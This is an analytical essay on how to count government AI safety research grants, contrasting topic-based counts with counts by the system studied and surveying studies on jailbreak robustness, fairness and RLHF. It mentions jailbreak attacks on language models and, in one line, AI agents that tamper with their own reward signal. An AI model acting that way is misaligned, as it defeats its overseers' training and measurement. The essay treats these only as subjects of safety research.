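# Classifying AI safety grants by the system studied instead of by topic

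## How AI safety grants are counted by topic, and what the alternative changes

Governments fund some AI safety research, mostly through grants to universities. Analysts who measure this spending usually choose which grants to count by topic. They read each award abstract, a short public description of the funded project, and assign the project a topic category based on the property or problem it addresses. Common categories are robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual, shifted or deliberately misleading inputs), fairness (keeping AI systems from treating people or groups unjustly), interpretability (explaining why a model gives a particular output) and privacy. The analysts then add up the money in the categories that seem to belong to "AI safety".

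A topic-based count includes every award in the chosen categories, whatever AI system the researchers study. The alternative includes an award only if it meets two conditions. The researchers must study either general-purpose AI (a model that can do many different tasks and be used in many applications) or a frontier-scale system (a general-purpose model at or near the largest scale or highest capability of its time), and the work must address a plausible path to severe harm.

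Two awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) both fund work on robustness, so a count by topic can group them together, while a count by system studied would separate them. Sarkar, in *CAREER: Robustifying Machine Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed to find and reduce weaknesses in the models that make decisions in self-driving cars and robotic aircraft. Award 2442716, worth up to $508,000 and running to July 2030, funds work on foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses. The researchers plan to develop fine-tuning methods that preserve what a model has already learned, defences for language models against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into output it should refuse), and safeguards for AI agents built from several subsystems.

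Both projects concern machine learning that fails under attack, and "robustness" is the right label for both. A topic-based count therefore adds their funding to the same total. That total works for measuring how much the government spends on reliable machine learning, but it doesn't show how much goes to the dangers of the most capable models, because it also includes research on driverless cars.

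### Four ways to sort an award

Public grant records give an outside analyst little information. A typical one is NSF's record of award 2443182, *CAREER: Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World*. It lists the title, abstract, lead researcher, university (North Carolina State), the NSF programs that funded the award, and its dates (July 2025 to June 2030), but it has no field for the kind of AI system studied. It also gives two amounts, an estimated total of $599,991 and the $331,063, about 55% of that total, that NSF had formally committed by June 2026. An analyst adding up grants has to state which amount they used.

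The name of the funding program rarely identifies the kind of system a grant studies. When NSF announced $10.9 million for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, a partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, it described the scope as including both autonomous and generative AI, so an award could be about a warehouse robot or a chatbot.

From the title and abstract, then, an analyst might try to sort an award by any of four things:

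- its topic, such as robustness or fairness;
- its object of study, such as a road-sign classifier or a large language model;
- the researchers' aim, meaning the problem they say they want to solve and for whom;
- the later use of the results, by the same team or by anyone else.

People often confuse the example in a grant's abstract with the system the grant studies. The abstract for the North Carolina State award illustrates an attack with a small sticker on a stop sign, which a self-driving car might then read as a speed limit. A hurried reader would classify the project under road signs, but NSF describes a plan to make robustness carry over from one data distribution to another, resist several kinds of attack at once, and certify robustness in changing environments. None of these goals is specific to cars, so the object of study is something like "machine-learning models in general".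 The project's stated aim is more dependable AI in biology, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

| Award | Topic | Object of study | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar | Robustness | Models in self-driving cars and robotic aircraft | Find and reduce weaknesses that attackers could exploit |
| NSF 2443182 | Robustness | Machine-learning models in general | Dependable AI in changing, real-world settings |
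| NSF 2442716 | Robustness | Foundation models, language models, AI agents | Make robustness a design property of such systems |

The table has no column for how results are later used because nobody could fill it in. The North Carolina State grant runs until 2030, and a certification method from the project might one day protect a language model or might never be used. An analyst who counts an award because its results "could help" with advanced AI is making a forecast, and almost any machine learning research could be counted on that basis.

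### The two-part test

The alternative counts an award if its object of study is general-purpose or frontier-scale AI and it addresses a plausible path to severe harm. Severe harm means harm above a threshold that each count must state, such as mass casualties or very large economic damage. The sum of the awards that meet both conditions is an object-based count.

A project can meet one part and fail the other. A project on gender bias in job advertisements written by a language model has a qualifying object but probably fails on severity. A project on a narrow model that balances an electricity grid might well address a severe harm, but it fails on the object, as does Sarkar's award. The North Carolina State award is harder to classify because "machine learning in general" includes language models without being about them. Coders need a written instruction for such cases to decide them consistently.

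Even the foundation-model award, which looks like the easy case, clearly passes only the first part of the test. Its researchers define a jailbreak as a malicious attempt to get "undesirable output". That could mean instructions for a weapon or an insult, and readers can't tell from the abstract which they mean. So the test still requires judgment, and it replaces "is this robustness?", which most readers would answer the same way, with two questions they may disagree about.

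Existing grant counts sort by topic, and nobody appears to have published a count of government grants that uses this test. The nearest evidence comes from conference papers sorted by similar rules, so it gives a share of papers rather than of grant money.

### A topic-based count in detail

*Trust Issues*, by the Washington policy organisation the Federation of American Scientists, is the most instructive example because it shows every step of its analysis. It estimates what share of AI funding from NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, went to "trustworthy AI" in fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

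They began by searching NSF's public award database for nine terms: AI, "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", ML, "computer vision", "natural language processing", NLP, "reinforcement learning" and RL. They chose these terms to miss as few relevant awards as possible, and accepted that many results would be irrelevant. The search returned about 1,000 awards a year. They gave each award a random number and kept the 100 with the lowest numbers from each year, which left 500 of roughly 5,000 awards.

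The researchers then read each award's title and abstract and, from these alone, assigned it a primary research direction, plus a second or third if it seemed to have several goals. Four directions made up trustworthy AI: interpretability, robustness (combined with "safety" in one category), fairness and privacy. Two more served for comparison. "Capabilities" covered work on making AI more competent, and "application" covered the use of existing AI in other fields, such as climate science. They put awards unrelated to AI in "other" and excluded them.

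By this method, about 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI funds went to trustworthy AI in a typical year, with no clear trend. Robustness took about 6%, interpretability about 2% and fairness about 2%. Only privacy's share changed, rising from 0.1% to about 5% according to the study's summary, and from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022 according to its body. When the analysts also counted projects with trustworthy AI as a second or third goal, the five-year share was about 18%.

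Reading abstracts turned up much more trustworthy-AI research than a list of dedicated programs would have. The federation estimated that NSF's programs with an explicit focus on trustworthiness received around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the nearly $800 million for all of NSF's AI research. That share covers the whole agency, while the share found by reading abstracts covers a single directorate, but the gap is so wide that general programs probably fund most trustworthy-AI research.

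The 6% for robustness is a rough estimate if it comes from 100 randomly drawn awards. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 2.8% to 12.5%, using Wilson's method, which works well for small proportions. For a category with 2 awards in 100, it runs from about 0.6% to 7%. Pooling all five years narrows the interval considerably, to 4.2% to 8.4% for 30 awards in 500.

The real uncertainty is larger than in these illustrations, for two reasons. First, the analysts discarded the non-AI awards from each year's 100, which left a smaller sample. If they discarded half, 6% would be 3 awards in 50, and the interval would widen to between 2% and 16%. Second, the published shares are shares of dollars, and awards differ greatly in size. A single $10 million award among 49 awards of $600,000 would make up about a quarter of that year's money.

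This affects how to read the rise in privacy funding, the study's most striking finding. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0 awards in 100 versus 6 in 100 about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. With 50 relevant awards a year, the same shares would mean a move from 0 to 3, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The growth may well be real, but the sample is weak evidence for it.

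A second problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the method depends heavily on individual judgment about categories with unclear boundaries. The federation's analysts warned of this but gave no figure for how often two readers would have sorted the same abstract the same way.

Counting grants by topic also doesn't show which systems the money supports. The federation's examples of trustworthy-AI research include a computer vision model that learns spurious patterns and an algorithm that ranks résumés. Neither is a general-purpose system, and a topic rule doesn't require one. The federation also urged NSF to consider a specific focus on making "large, advanced foundation models, such as GPT-4" more trustworthy, but the count can't show how much NSF was already spending on that. The 6% for robustness might include a good deal of work on foundation models or almost none. The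 dates suggest almost none, since fiscal year 2022 ended two months before ChatGPT came out, but they don't settle the question.

The analysts published their sample with the label they gave each award. Someone could therefore classify the same 500 abstracts by the system studied and get a first figure on that basis without drawing a new sample.

### A broader definition, for papers

The federation picked four topics and left out the rest. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead defined the whole field of AI safety as research focused on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, with minimal harmful side effects, once they are in real-world use. ETO took its definition of "AI system" from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That definition covers any machine-based system that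 turns inputs into predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives, so it includes road-sign classifiers as well as language models.

Under ETO's rule, the topics that ordinarily qualify include robustness, explainability, undesired bias, the alignment of AI with human values and intentions, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and testing before and during deployment. The rule excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, so the federation's fastest-growing category would mostly not count. It also excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness is, surveys of AI researchers, and projects that use AI to improve safety in other areas, such as crime prevention. An article whose relevance is unclear is assumed not to qualify.

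ETO includes research on side effects only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does. It gives an article on how large-scale AI deployment might destabilise certain types of government as an example of work that is too remote. Such an article could pass the two-part test if it dealt with general-purpose AI and the instability were severe enough. Switching from a topic-based count to an object-based one therefore removes work on narrow systems but, depending on the topic rule, can also add work that the topic rule excludes.

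ETO applied its definition to far more papers than anyone could read, so it used a classifier. Staff at CSET labelled a set of articles by hand, and the team then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to imitate those labels. It kept a rule only if at least 74% of its predictions were correct on a development set. The team used the remaining rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained the classifier on those labels. Using that classifier, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. ETO calls the numbers estimates because the definition is very broad by design and the classifier sometimes flags articles that do not belong.

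The gap between this 2% and the federation's 10% to 15% does not show that NSF favours safety, because the two figures measure different things. The federation measured dollars from one NSF directorate, while ETO measured articles with English titles and abstracts from around the world. Privacy explains little of the gap, since the federation's share would still be about 10% without it. Part of the rest may come from how people write, because a grant applicant has more reason to stress that a method will be reliable and trustworthy than a researcher reporting a better benchmark score does. Neither figure measures how much of the work concerns general-purpose AI.

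### Where keywords fail

Both teams started with keywords but didn't rely on them alone. This was wise because many AI safety terms have other meanings elsewhere in science. "Alignment" can mean making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, but it can also mean matching up two stretches of DNA, pairing pictures with captions, or fitting a school curriculum to state standards, and NSF funds all of these. "Bias" can mean prejudice, the systematic error of a statistical estimator, a constant inside a neural network, or a voltage across a transistor, so a count of fairness grants based on that word may include some electronics grants.

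A search can also miss awards that belong, and this error is harder to notice than including awards that don't. NSF's award 2442716 is about attacks on language models, but a search for "alignment" or "large language model" would miss it because its abstract contains neither term. The abstract uses "language models" and "large pretrained models" instead.

CSET tested methods for a simpler task, identifying which papers are AI research. Working in English, it compared a trained classifier with several other methods, including keyword search. The other methods missed more papers from important AI conferences and made far more mistakes among science and engineering preprints. If keyword search is unreliable for identifying AI papers, it is unlikely to do better at identifying which AI system a paper studies.

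Standard phrasing in abstracts also complicates counting by topic. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that many NSF abstracts describe efforts to bring researchers from underrepresented groups into the project. Its analysts did not count this as fairness because it concerns who does the research, not how a model treats people, a distinction that a keyword search cannot make.

In February 2025 Ted Cruz, the chair of the US Senate Commerce Committee, published a list of more than 3,000 NSF awards that committee staff had flagged, with the help of keywords, as promoting diversity programmes or left-wing ideology. Reporters who read the awards found ordinary science among them, including plant research that used "diversify" in its biological sense. Counting AI safety grants by keyword risks the same mistake.

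The basic search term became unstable on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order doesn't apply to existing grants or other earlier documents, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). It also leaves the legal meaning unchanged. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a National Institutes of Health notice to grant applicants, applies the new name to the statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including systems as narrow as a road-sign classifier.

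Federal agencies have adopted the term "super intelligence" unevenly. NSF's web page *Super Intelligence* dates the foundation's investment in super intelligence research to the early 1960s, but the page's link for finding "funding in SI" still runs a search for "artificial intelligence". In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that half of the 12 projects listed in an Energy Department announcement of awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science" still had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term, so a count that combines federal and state money has to account for both terms.

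The damage to a topic-based count is manageable. An analyst who searches only for the old terms will probably miss some awards made after September 2026, and might mistake the gap for a cut in funding. The analyst can avoid this by searching for both the old and new terms in every year and removing duplicates by award number. Searches for "SI" still need care, because it also stands for the International System of Units and, if the search ignores capitals, for silicon.

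An object-based count can no longer rely on the word "superintelligence" to identify grants about the most advanced systems. The word used to be rare in grant abstracts and meant a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so an abstract that contained it was very likely about those systems. In a federal document from late 2026, it may mean any software that makes predictions. A person has to read the abstract to find out which meaning applies, or give it to a language model, whose labels need checking just as a person's would.

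### What topic counts do well

Counting by topic is the better method for some questions, as CSET's analysis of US government grants from 2017 to May 2023 shows. CSET applied one definition of AI research to all agencies and found that AI accounted for about 9% of grants, a share that held steady over the last five years of the period. The share varied widely between agencies, and was roughly a quarter at each of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. This comparison is useful without knowing which systems the researchers studied, and requiring that information would have meant far more work.

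Topic counts are also good for measuring trends, because an error that stays the same from year to year mostly cancels out. ETO's broad definition may include too much, but if it did so to the same degree in 2018 and 2023, the 312% growth it found between those years is more trustworthy than the 2% share. What counts as a frontier-scale system changes over time, and a language model at the frontier in 2022 is unremarkable in 2026. Under a rule tied to such systems, two awards with the same abstract, made four years apart, could be classified differently.

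## Whether the count should depend on the system studied

An analyst has to decide what the count is for before choosing search terms. It could measure how much a government spends on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, or how much it spends on making any AI system less harmful. A grant to stop vandals from fooling a driverless car's camera clearly helps make AI less harmful, but it is much less clear whether it helps prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

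The case for the two-part test has three premises:

- severe risk comes mainly from general-purpose systems;
- findings about narrow systems, such as the car's camera, often do not carry over to general-purpose ones;
- a total that mixes the two therefore overstates the effort going into severe risks.

The claim about whether safety research on one kind of system carries over to another matters most. If research on cameras reliably made language models safer too, there would be little reason to separate the two kinds of research.

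### Where severe risk comes from

The safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish give some support to the claim about severe risk, because they focus on dangers that a road-sign classifier can't contribute to. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a critical study of the field's boundaries, report that the frameworks converge on a short list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of human control over AI.

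But the companies wrote these frameworks about their own products, which are general-purpose models, and had no reason to compare them with anything else. The frameworks are evidence that general-purpose models could cause severe harm, not that narrow ones couldn't. A narrow model that helps run a power grid, for example, could plausibly do so. So the premise is a reasonable presumption, and an analyst who doubts it can record severe risks from narrow systems on a separate line, which takes little extra work if someone is already reading the abstracts.

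### Whether findings on narrow systems carry over

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument that they don't in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They compare attacks on language models with the older problem of attacks on image classifiers. Someone attacking a classifier wants a wrong label, and in the standard setup may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Researchers measure success by the classifier's accuracy on a test set. To find a good attack, they calculate which small pixel changes would increase the error most and apply them.

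Little of this works for language models. The attacker wants "harmful" text, which has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the output. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. The attacker can write any prompt and, with access to the model itself, can retrain it. Text also comes in separate units that can't be adjusted smoothly like pixels, so searching for attacks is much less efficient. In early 2025, human attackers still found worse failures than automated methods.

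The contrast is especially sharp for machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something. The goal for a classifier was to remove the influence of one training example, and exact solutions exist. For a language model, the goal may be to remove knowledge of biological weapons while keeping knowledge of virology. The weapons knowledge is spread over many documents, and nobody has a clear test of whether it has been removed.

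Rando and colleagues also argue that an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions. This is their answer to the view that language models are the easier case because a language model only has to avoid ever explaining how to build a bomb, while a classifier must label every picture correctly.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. One of their examples is a standard check on experiments with image classifiers. An attacker with no limits should always succeed, because they can replace the picture with a different one, so if a defence stops even that attacker, something is wrong with the experiment. The check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks with no limits often fail even without a good defence.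 The older principle that a defence shouldn't rely on attackers not knowing how it works still applies.

Both are position papers, and they argue only that the problems have become harder, not that narrow research is useless. Rando and colleagues say that even the pixel problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, so there was no finished solution to carry over. They also recommend that scientific work return to small, formally defined problems like the pixel problem. Such a problem would pass the first part of the two-part test if it concerned language models, but not if it concerned road signs.

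Fairness research faces a similar problem. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) asked whether formal definitions of fairness built for narrow tools could apply to a general-purpose model. The simplest definition requires that a model never receive a sensitive attribute such as gender. A lender can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, but nobody can delete gender from the text of the web, and language models can infer a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit profiles. Other definitions, such as those requiring equal error rates across groups, make sense for a tool that makes one kind of decision about one population, but a chatbot does thousands of tasks for many kinds of people.

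One of the definitions sometimes carries over. It requires a search tool to give competing businesses a fair share of attention, and an evaluator can apply the same standard to a chatbot that recommends coffee shops in San Francisco. But if a user asks how coffee beans are roasted, the chatbot may draw its answer from websites it never shows, so there is no attention to share. Anthis and colleagues still see promise in testing fairness one context at a time, so the older methods may remain useful when a language model does a narrow job, such as screening résumés.

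#### Methods that did transfer

The best-known transfer of a method from small systems to language models began with video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People chose the better of two short clips of a program's behaviour, and the program learned its goal from these choices. It needed human feedback on less than 1% of its actions, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach it a complex new behaviour. Developers later used the same approach to make language models helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. A 2017 count limited to general-purpose systems would have excluded this work, unless it made an exception for early safety research on small systems.

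Constrained reinforcement learning has also been extended to language models. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, and the constrained version also limits how much harm the system may do along the way. *Safe RLHF*, a 2024 method for tuning language models, uses the same mathematics. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it as using one model to score each answer for helpfulness (r) and another to score it for harm (c). Training then maximises the average r while keeping the average c at or below a fixed limit d. In practice, the algorithm maximises r − λ(c − d) and adjusts the penalty weight λ during training. Because the limit applies to an average, a model could satisfy it and still occasionally give a disastrous answer.

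One privacy method kept its mathematical guarantee when applied to a language model, but the model was much less capable. Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. A training method from 2016 does this by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used this method to train a language model with a billion parameters from scratch. They took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each, and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested showed some. But the model scored 11 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 40 for an ordinary Google model of the same size, and they judged it about as useful overall as non-private models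 from five years earlier.

The guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, so a secret that appears in many sequences gets weaker protection. This problem hardly arises when each training example is a separate photograph.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to cope with them, is a mixed case. The first version for language models required a slow search for jailbreak prompts. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a faster version that alters the lists of numbers representing words inside the model instead of the words themselves. These numbers can change smoothly, so researchers can use a search method from image research and keep each change within a fixed distance ε, much like the limit on pixels.

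Fu and Wang proved that, in a heavily simplified language model, training with a larger ε gives a better guarantee against attacks on the input itself. They then tested an improved version of the training on six real language models against six kinds of jailbreak, and found a better balance between resisting attacks and staying useful. But Rando and colleagues call this family of defences ad hoc, because nobody can state precisely how much security it provides for a real language model.

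#### A shared problem

Narrow research might also help by isolating a problem that general-purpose systems share. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied which images a classifier confidently puts in a category such as "cat". Each of their small test images consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that a standard network confidently classified as cats could vary in about 3,060 independent ways, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs from one category. Almost any picture is therefore close to one the network would classify as a cat, which may explain why tiny changes to an image can make the network misclassify it. Across 18 networks, those with less of this excess variety resisted attacks better.

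The same gap appeared in CLIP, a much broader model that connects images with text, so the finding extends beyond narrow classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues call attacks on classifiers a warm-up problem for aligning AI with human intentions, and warn that the full problem may be harder. The gap remained large in the most robust networks they tested. On this evidence, narrow and general systems share a weakness, and nobody has yet found a fix that works for either.

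Overall, methods have carried over better than guarantees or ways of measuring success, with differential privacy as a partial exception. Successes are also easier to remember than failures, and nobody appears to have counted the techniques from narrow systems that researchers tried on language models and abandoned, so the success rate is unknown. Research on narrow systems sometimes leads to progress on general-purpose ones, but spending on it is a poor measure of that progress.

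### What a mixed total hides

Suppose an agency spends $40 million on the robustness of narrow systems and $10 million on the robustness of language models. A reader who takes the $50 million total as spending on language models overestimates that spending by a factor of five. If the agency spends $55 million on narrow systems and $5 million on language models the following year, the total rises by 20% while the spending on language models halves.

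The mistake is labeling such a total "AI safety" instead of "robust machine learning". Counting only general-purpose work has the opposite fault, because it leaves out narrow research that will later turn out to help.

### The argument for counting everything that reduces harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, hold that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI, whatever the harm and whatever the system. They reject limiting the field to catastrophic harm, but their definition still leaves out much of the work on who may legitimately hold power over AI and on justice for people AI has already harmed.

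They say a good definition should explain what unites the research people already accept as AI safety, and that adopting it should help reduce the harm AI causes.

Critics of a catastrophe-only definition argue that it fails to explain what unites the field. Much of the central work, including robustness, interpretability and training on human preferences, consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such things, so they consider it arbitrary to call research on one "safety" and exclude research on the other.

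That is a good argument about how to define a field, but someone adding up grants doesn't have to define one. A health ministry can publish its spending on childhood leukaemia without implying that other research isn't about cancer. Similarly, a count based on the system studied can be one labelled line in a table, next to a broader total. The example of hate speech and bombs even favours sorting by the system studied, since both outputs come from a language model and only the condition about severe harm would separate them.

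Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare ways of organising research by how well they reduce harm. If funders rank projects by how much harm they would prevent, work on catastrophes comes first whenever it would prevent the most. If funders restrict the field to catastrophes, they exclude other projects however much harm those would prevent, and governments stop consulting the experts who work on them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name.

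Labelling the line is therefore only a partial answer. Published figures influence budgets, and funders could come to treat a line meant as a description as a definition of what deserves money. But funders who rank projects by the harm they prevent also need separate figures. The first million dollars spent on a neglected problem will usually do more good than the hundredth million spent on a popular one, so these funders need to know how much each problem already gets, which a single total for all harm-reducing research doesn't show.

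Harding and Kirk-Giannini also raise a worry about gatekeeping that is harder to answer. Two teams could run similar experiments on today's models, but only the team that already believes in catastrophic risk would add a paragraph connecting them to future systems. A count that relies on that paragraph would partly measure the researchers' beliefs. The condition about the system studied mostly avoids this problem, because a team either works on language models or doesn't. The condition about severe harm is much more vulnerable to it, so the analyst has to judge the planned work rather than its framing. Neither condition assesses the quality of the work, such as whether a safety metric merely tracks a model's general capability.

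### What published safety research covers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also argue for a broad field, based on what researchers publish. On November 1, 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic work. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search found 2,666 papers, and a further search starting from 11 influential papers added 117.

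They screened the titles and abstracts, then read the full texts, and kept 383 papers, about one in seven. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't mention a need for safe AI, or had no lessons beyond one application.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the remaining papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that go wrong when data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as AI agents that tamper with their own reward signal, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety has always covered many ordinary risks. They argue that treating it as a field about existential risk could exclude researchers, mislead the public and create resistance to safety measures.

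The search terms partly explain the result. "Robust" is an old statistical term for methods that tolerate outliers, so a search for it will find papers about outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also searched less than a year after ChatGPT came out and mostly left out preprints and company research, where much of the work on language models appears. They acknowledge both limitations. But they also removed papers tied to one application, which probably made ordinary risks look less common than they are.

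Even if noisy data is the largest subject among papers on AI safety, that result describes what researchers study under the name of safety, and a government may need to know something else. The result also gives some support to the worry about mixed totals, because a grant total labelled "AI safety" could include a lot of similar work, though nobody has checked this for grants.

### Who decides which harms are severe

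Silva and Oduro object that whoever defines AI safety decides whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They note that most company frameworks would not trigger safeguards when a model discriminates by race, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

Silva and Oduro tested the objection on 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. A language model sorted the papers using a deliberately narrow definition of safety based on the company frameworks. Of the 2,182 papers it labelled as safety, eight mentioned race and none made it a central topic. Silva and Oduro admit that their definition puts most research on bias under "ethics" by design, so they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race. Only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm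 speakers of African American English.

Every counting rule requires a judgment about which harms are severe. If an analyst defines severe harm by the number of deaths in a single event, the count will leave out work on a hospital algorithm that refers too few Black patients for care, even if the algorithm causes many deaths over the years. The analyst can state the threshold, say who chose it, and report how much money went to work on harms below it.

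A narrow count can also be useful to its critics. Silva and Oduro applied the companies' definition strictly, which let them show what it leaves out. Part of their rule depended on the system studied. They classified work on the robustness of narrow vision models as "reliability" and work on the robustness of language models as "safety".

### Which count suits which question

An analyst who applies the two conditions separately can sort all harm-reducing AI research into four groups, here with an example of each:

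| | General-purpose or frontier-scale AI | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe harm** | Stopping a language model from giving instructions for weapons | Preventing failures in a model that balances a power grid |
| **Other harm** | Reducing gender bias in job advertisements that a language model writes | Making a road-sign classifier ignore stickers |

The two-part test counts only the top-left group, which is the right figure for a legislator asking whether public research is keeping up with the dangers of frontier models. A civil rights agency worried about chatbots needs the whole left-hand column, and an official responsible for critical infrastructure needs the whole top row. A science agency that wants to report everything it does to make AI less harmful needs the sum of all four groups. A topic-based count takes less work, but it is an incomplete approximation to that sum. A funder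 deciding where the next grant would do the most good needs the four figures separately.

Analysts often aren't told what the count is for. The safest choice is then to publish the topic-based total and the top-left figure side by side, and to label neither simply "AI safety spending".

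## Which systems qualify

The first half of the two-part test is whether a project studies general-purpose or frontier-scale AI. Legislators have defined both terms, and an analyst can borrow their wording, but they wrote it for companies, which know how they trained their own models. An analyst usually has only an award abstract, and can't count grants using a definition that depends on facts abstracts leave out.

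### Defining a system by its generality

Under Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems. The definition leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, which makes sense in a law about products. A count of research grants has to drop that exception, because otherwise a language model that a university trains for an experiment and never releases wouldn't qualify.

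SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws, 2025). "Adaptable" is weaker than the EU's "capable of competently performing", which matters for older language models such as BERT, released by Google in 2018. Researchers could retrain BERT to sort film reviews or pick out names in a text, but each retrained copy did one job. BERT is adaptable to many tasks but competent at few of them without retraining. An analyst who adopts the Californian wording may therefore count a lot of ordinary language research from before ChatGPT.

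The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a rough numerical test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic a computer performs) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The Commission allows exceptions both above and below the threshold. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, reports that the Commission's working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP, so the exact figure shouldn't be relied on heavily.

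To apply a generality rule, a coder only needs to learn from the abstract what kind of system the researchers will study. NSF's *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models*, a $300,000 award, qualifies based on its title alone. A mention of a "foundation model" or "chatbot" would usually be enough too. A grant to study a biological design tool doesn't qualify, however dangerous the tool might be, and belongs on the separate line for severe risks from narrow systems.

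### Defining a system by its training compute

The laws set higher compute thresholds to pick out the most advanced models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* as it stood in July 2026. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer.

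Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train, which would put it above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

To use either threshold, a coder would have to know which model the researchers will study and how much compute was used to train it. Developers often don't publish the compute figure. When they don't, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3 Opus. An error of average size would put the true figure at either 0.7 or 3.5 × 10²⁵, so the model could be above or below the EU threshold.

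Abstracts rarely identify the model precisely enough for a reader to look up its training compute. Applicants write them before the work starts, often about models that other people trained, and expect to switch to newer ones along the way. Nobody appears to have counted how many abstracts state training compute, but finished papers probably identify models more precisely than abstracts do, because they are longer and their authors know exactly what they ran. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract every AI model mentioned in 74,029 papers on language processing. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models (those available only through the company's own service) gave an exact version, and 28% couldn't be matched to any dated release, often because the paper just said "ChatGPT".

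Some projects study a whole class of systems instead of a particular model. For example, NSF's *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI* funds theory about how "frontier AI models", including state-of-the-art language models, perform so well. A class of systems has no single training compute figure.

### Defining a system by its capability

CSET describes frontier AI as general-purpose systems at or just beyond the current cutting edge. This is closer to people's concerns than a compute figure. The EU's compute threshold is itself a proxy for being at the cutting edge, since the EU defines "high impact" as matching or exceeding the most advanced models.

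It is also the hardest definition to apply. The coder would need to know the exact model, the date of the experiments and how the model ranked among those available then, which depends on the ranking used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models (those anyone can download) 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. With a cut-off of seven months, the same open-weight model could qualify on public tests but not on private ones.

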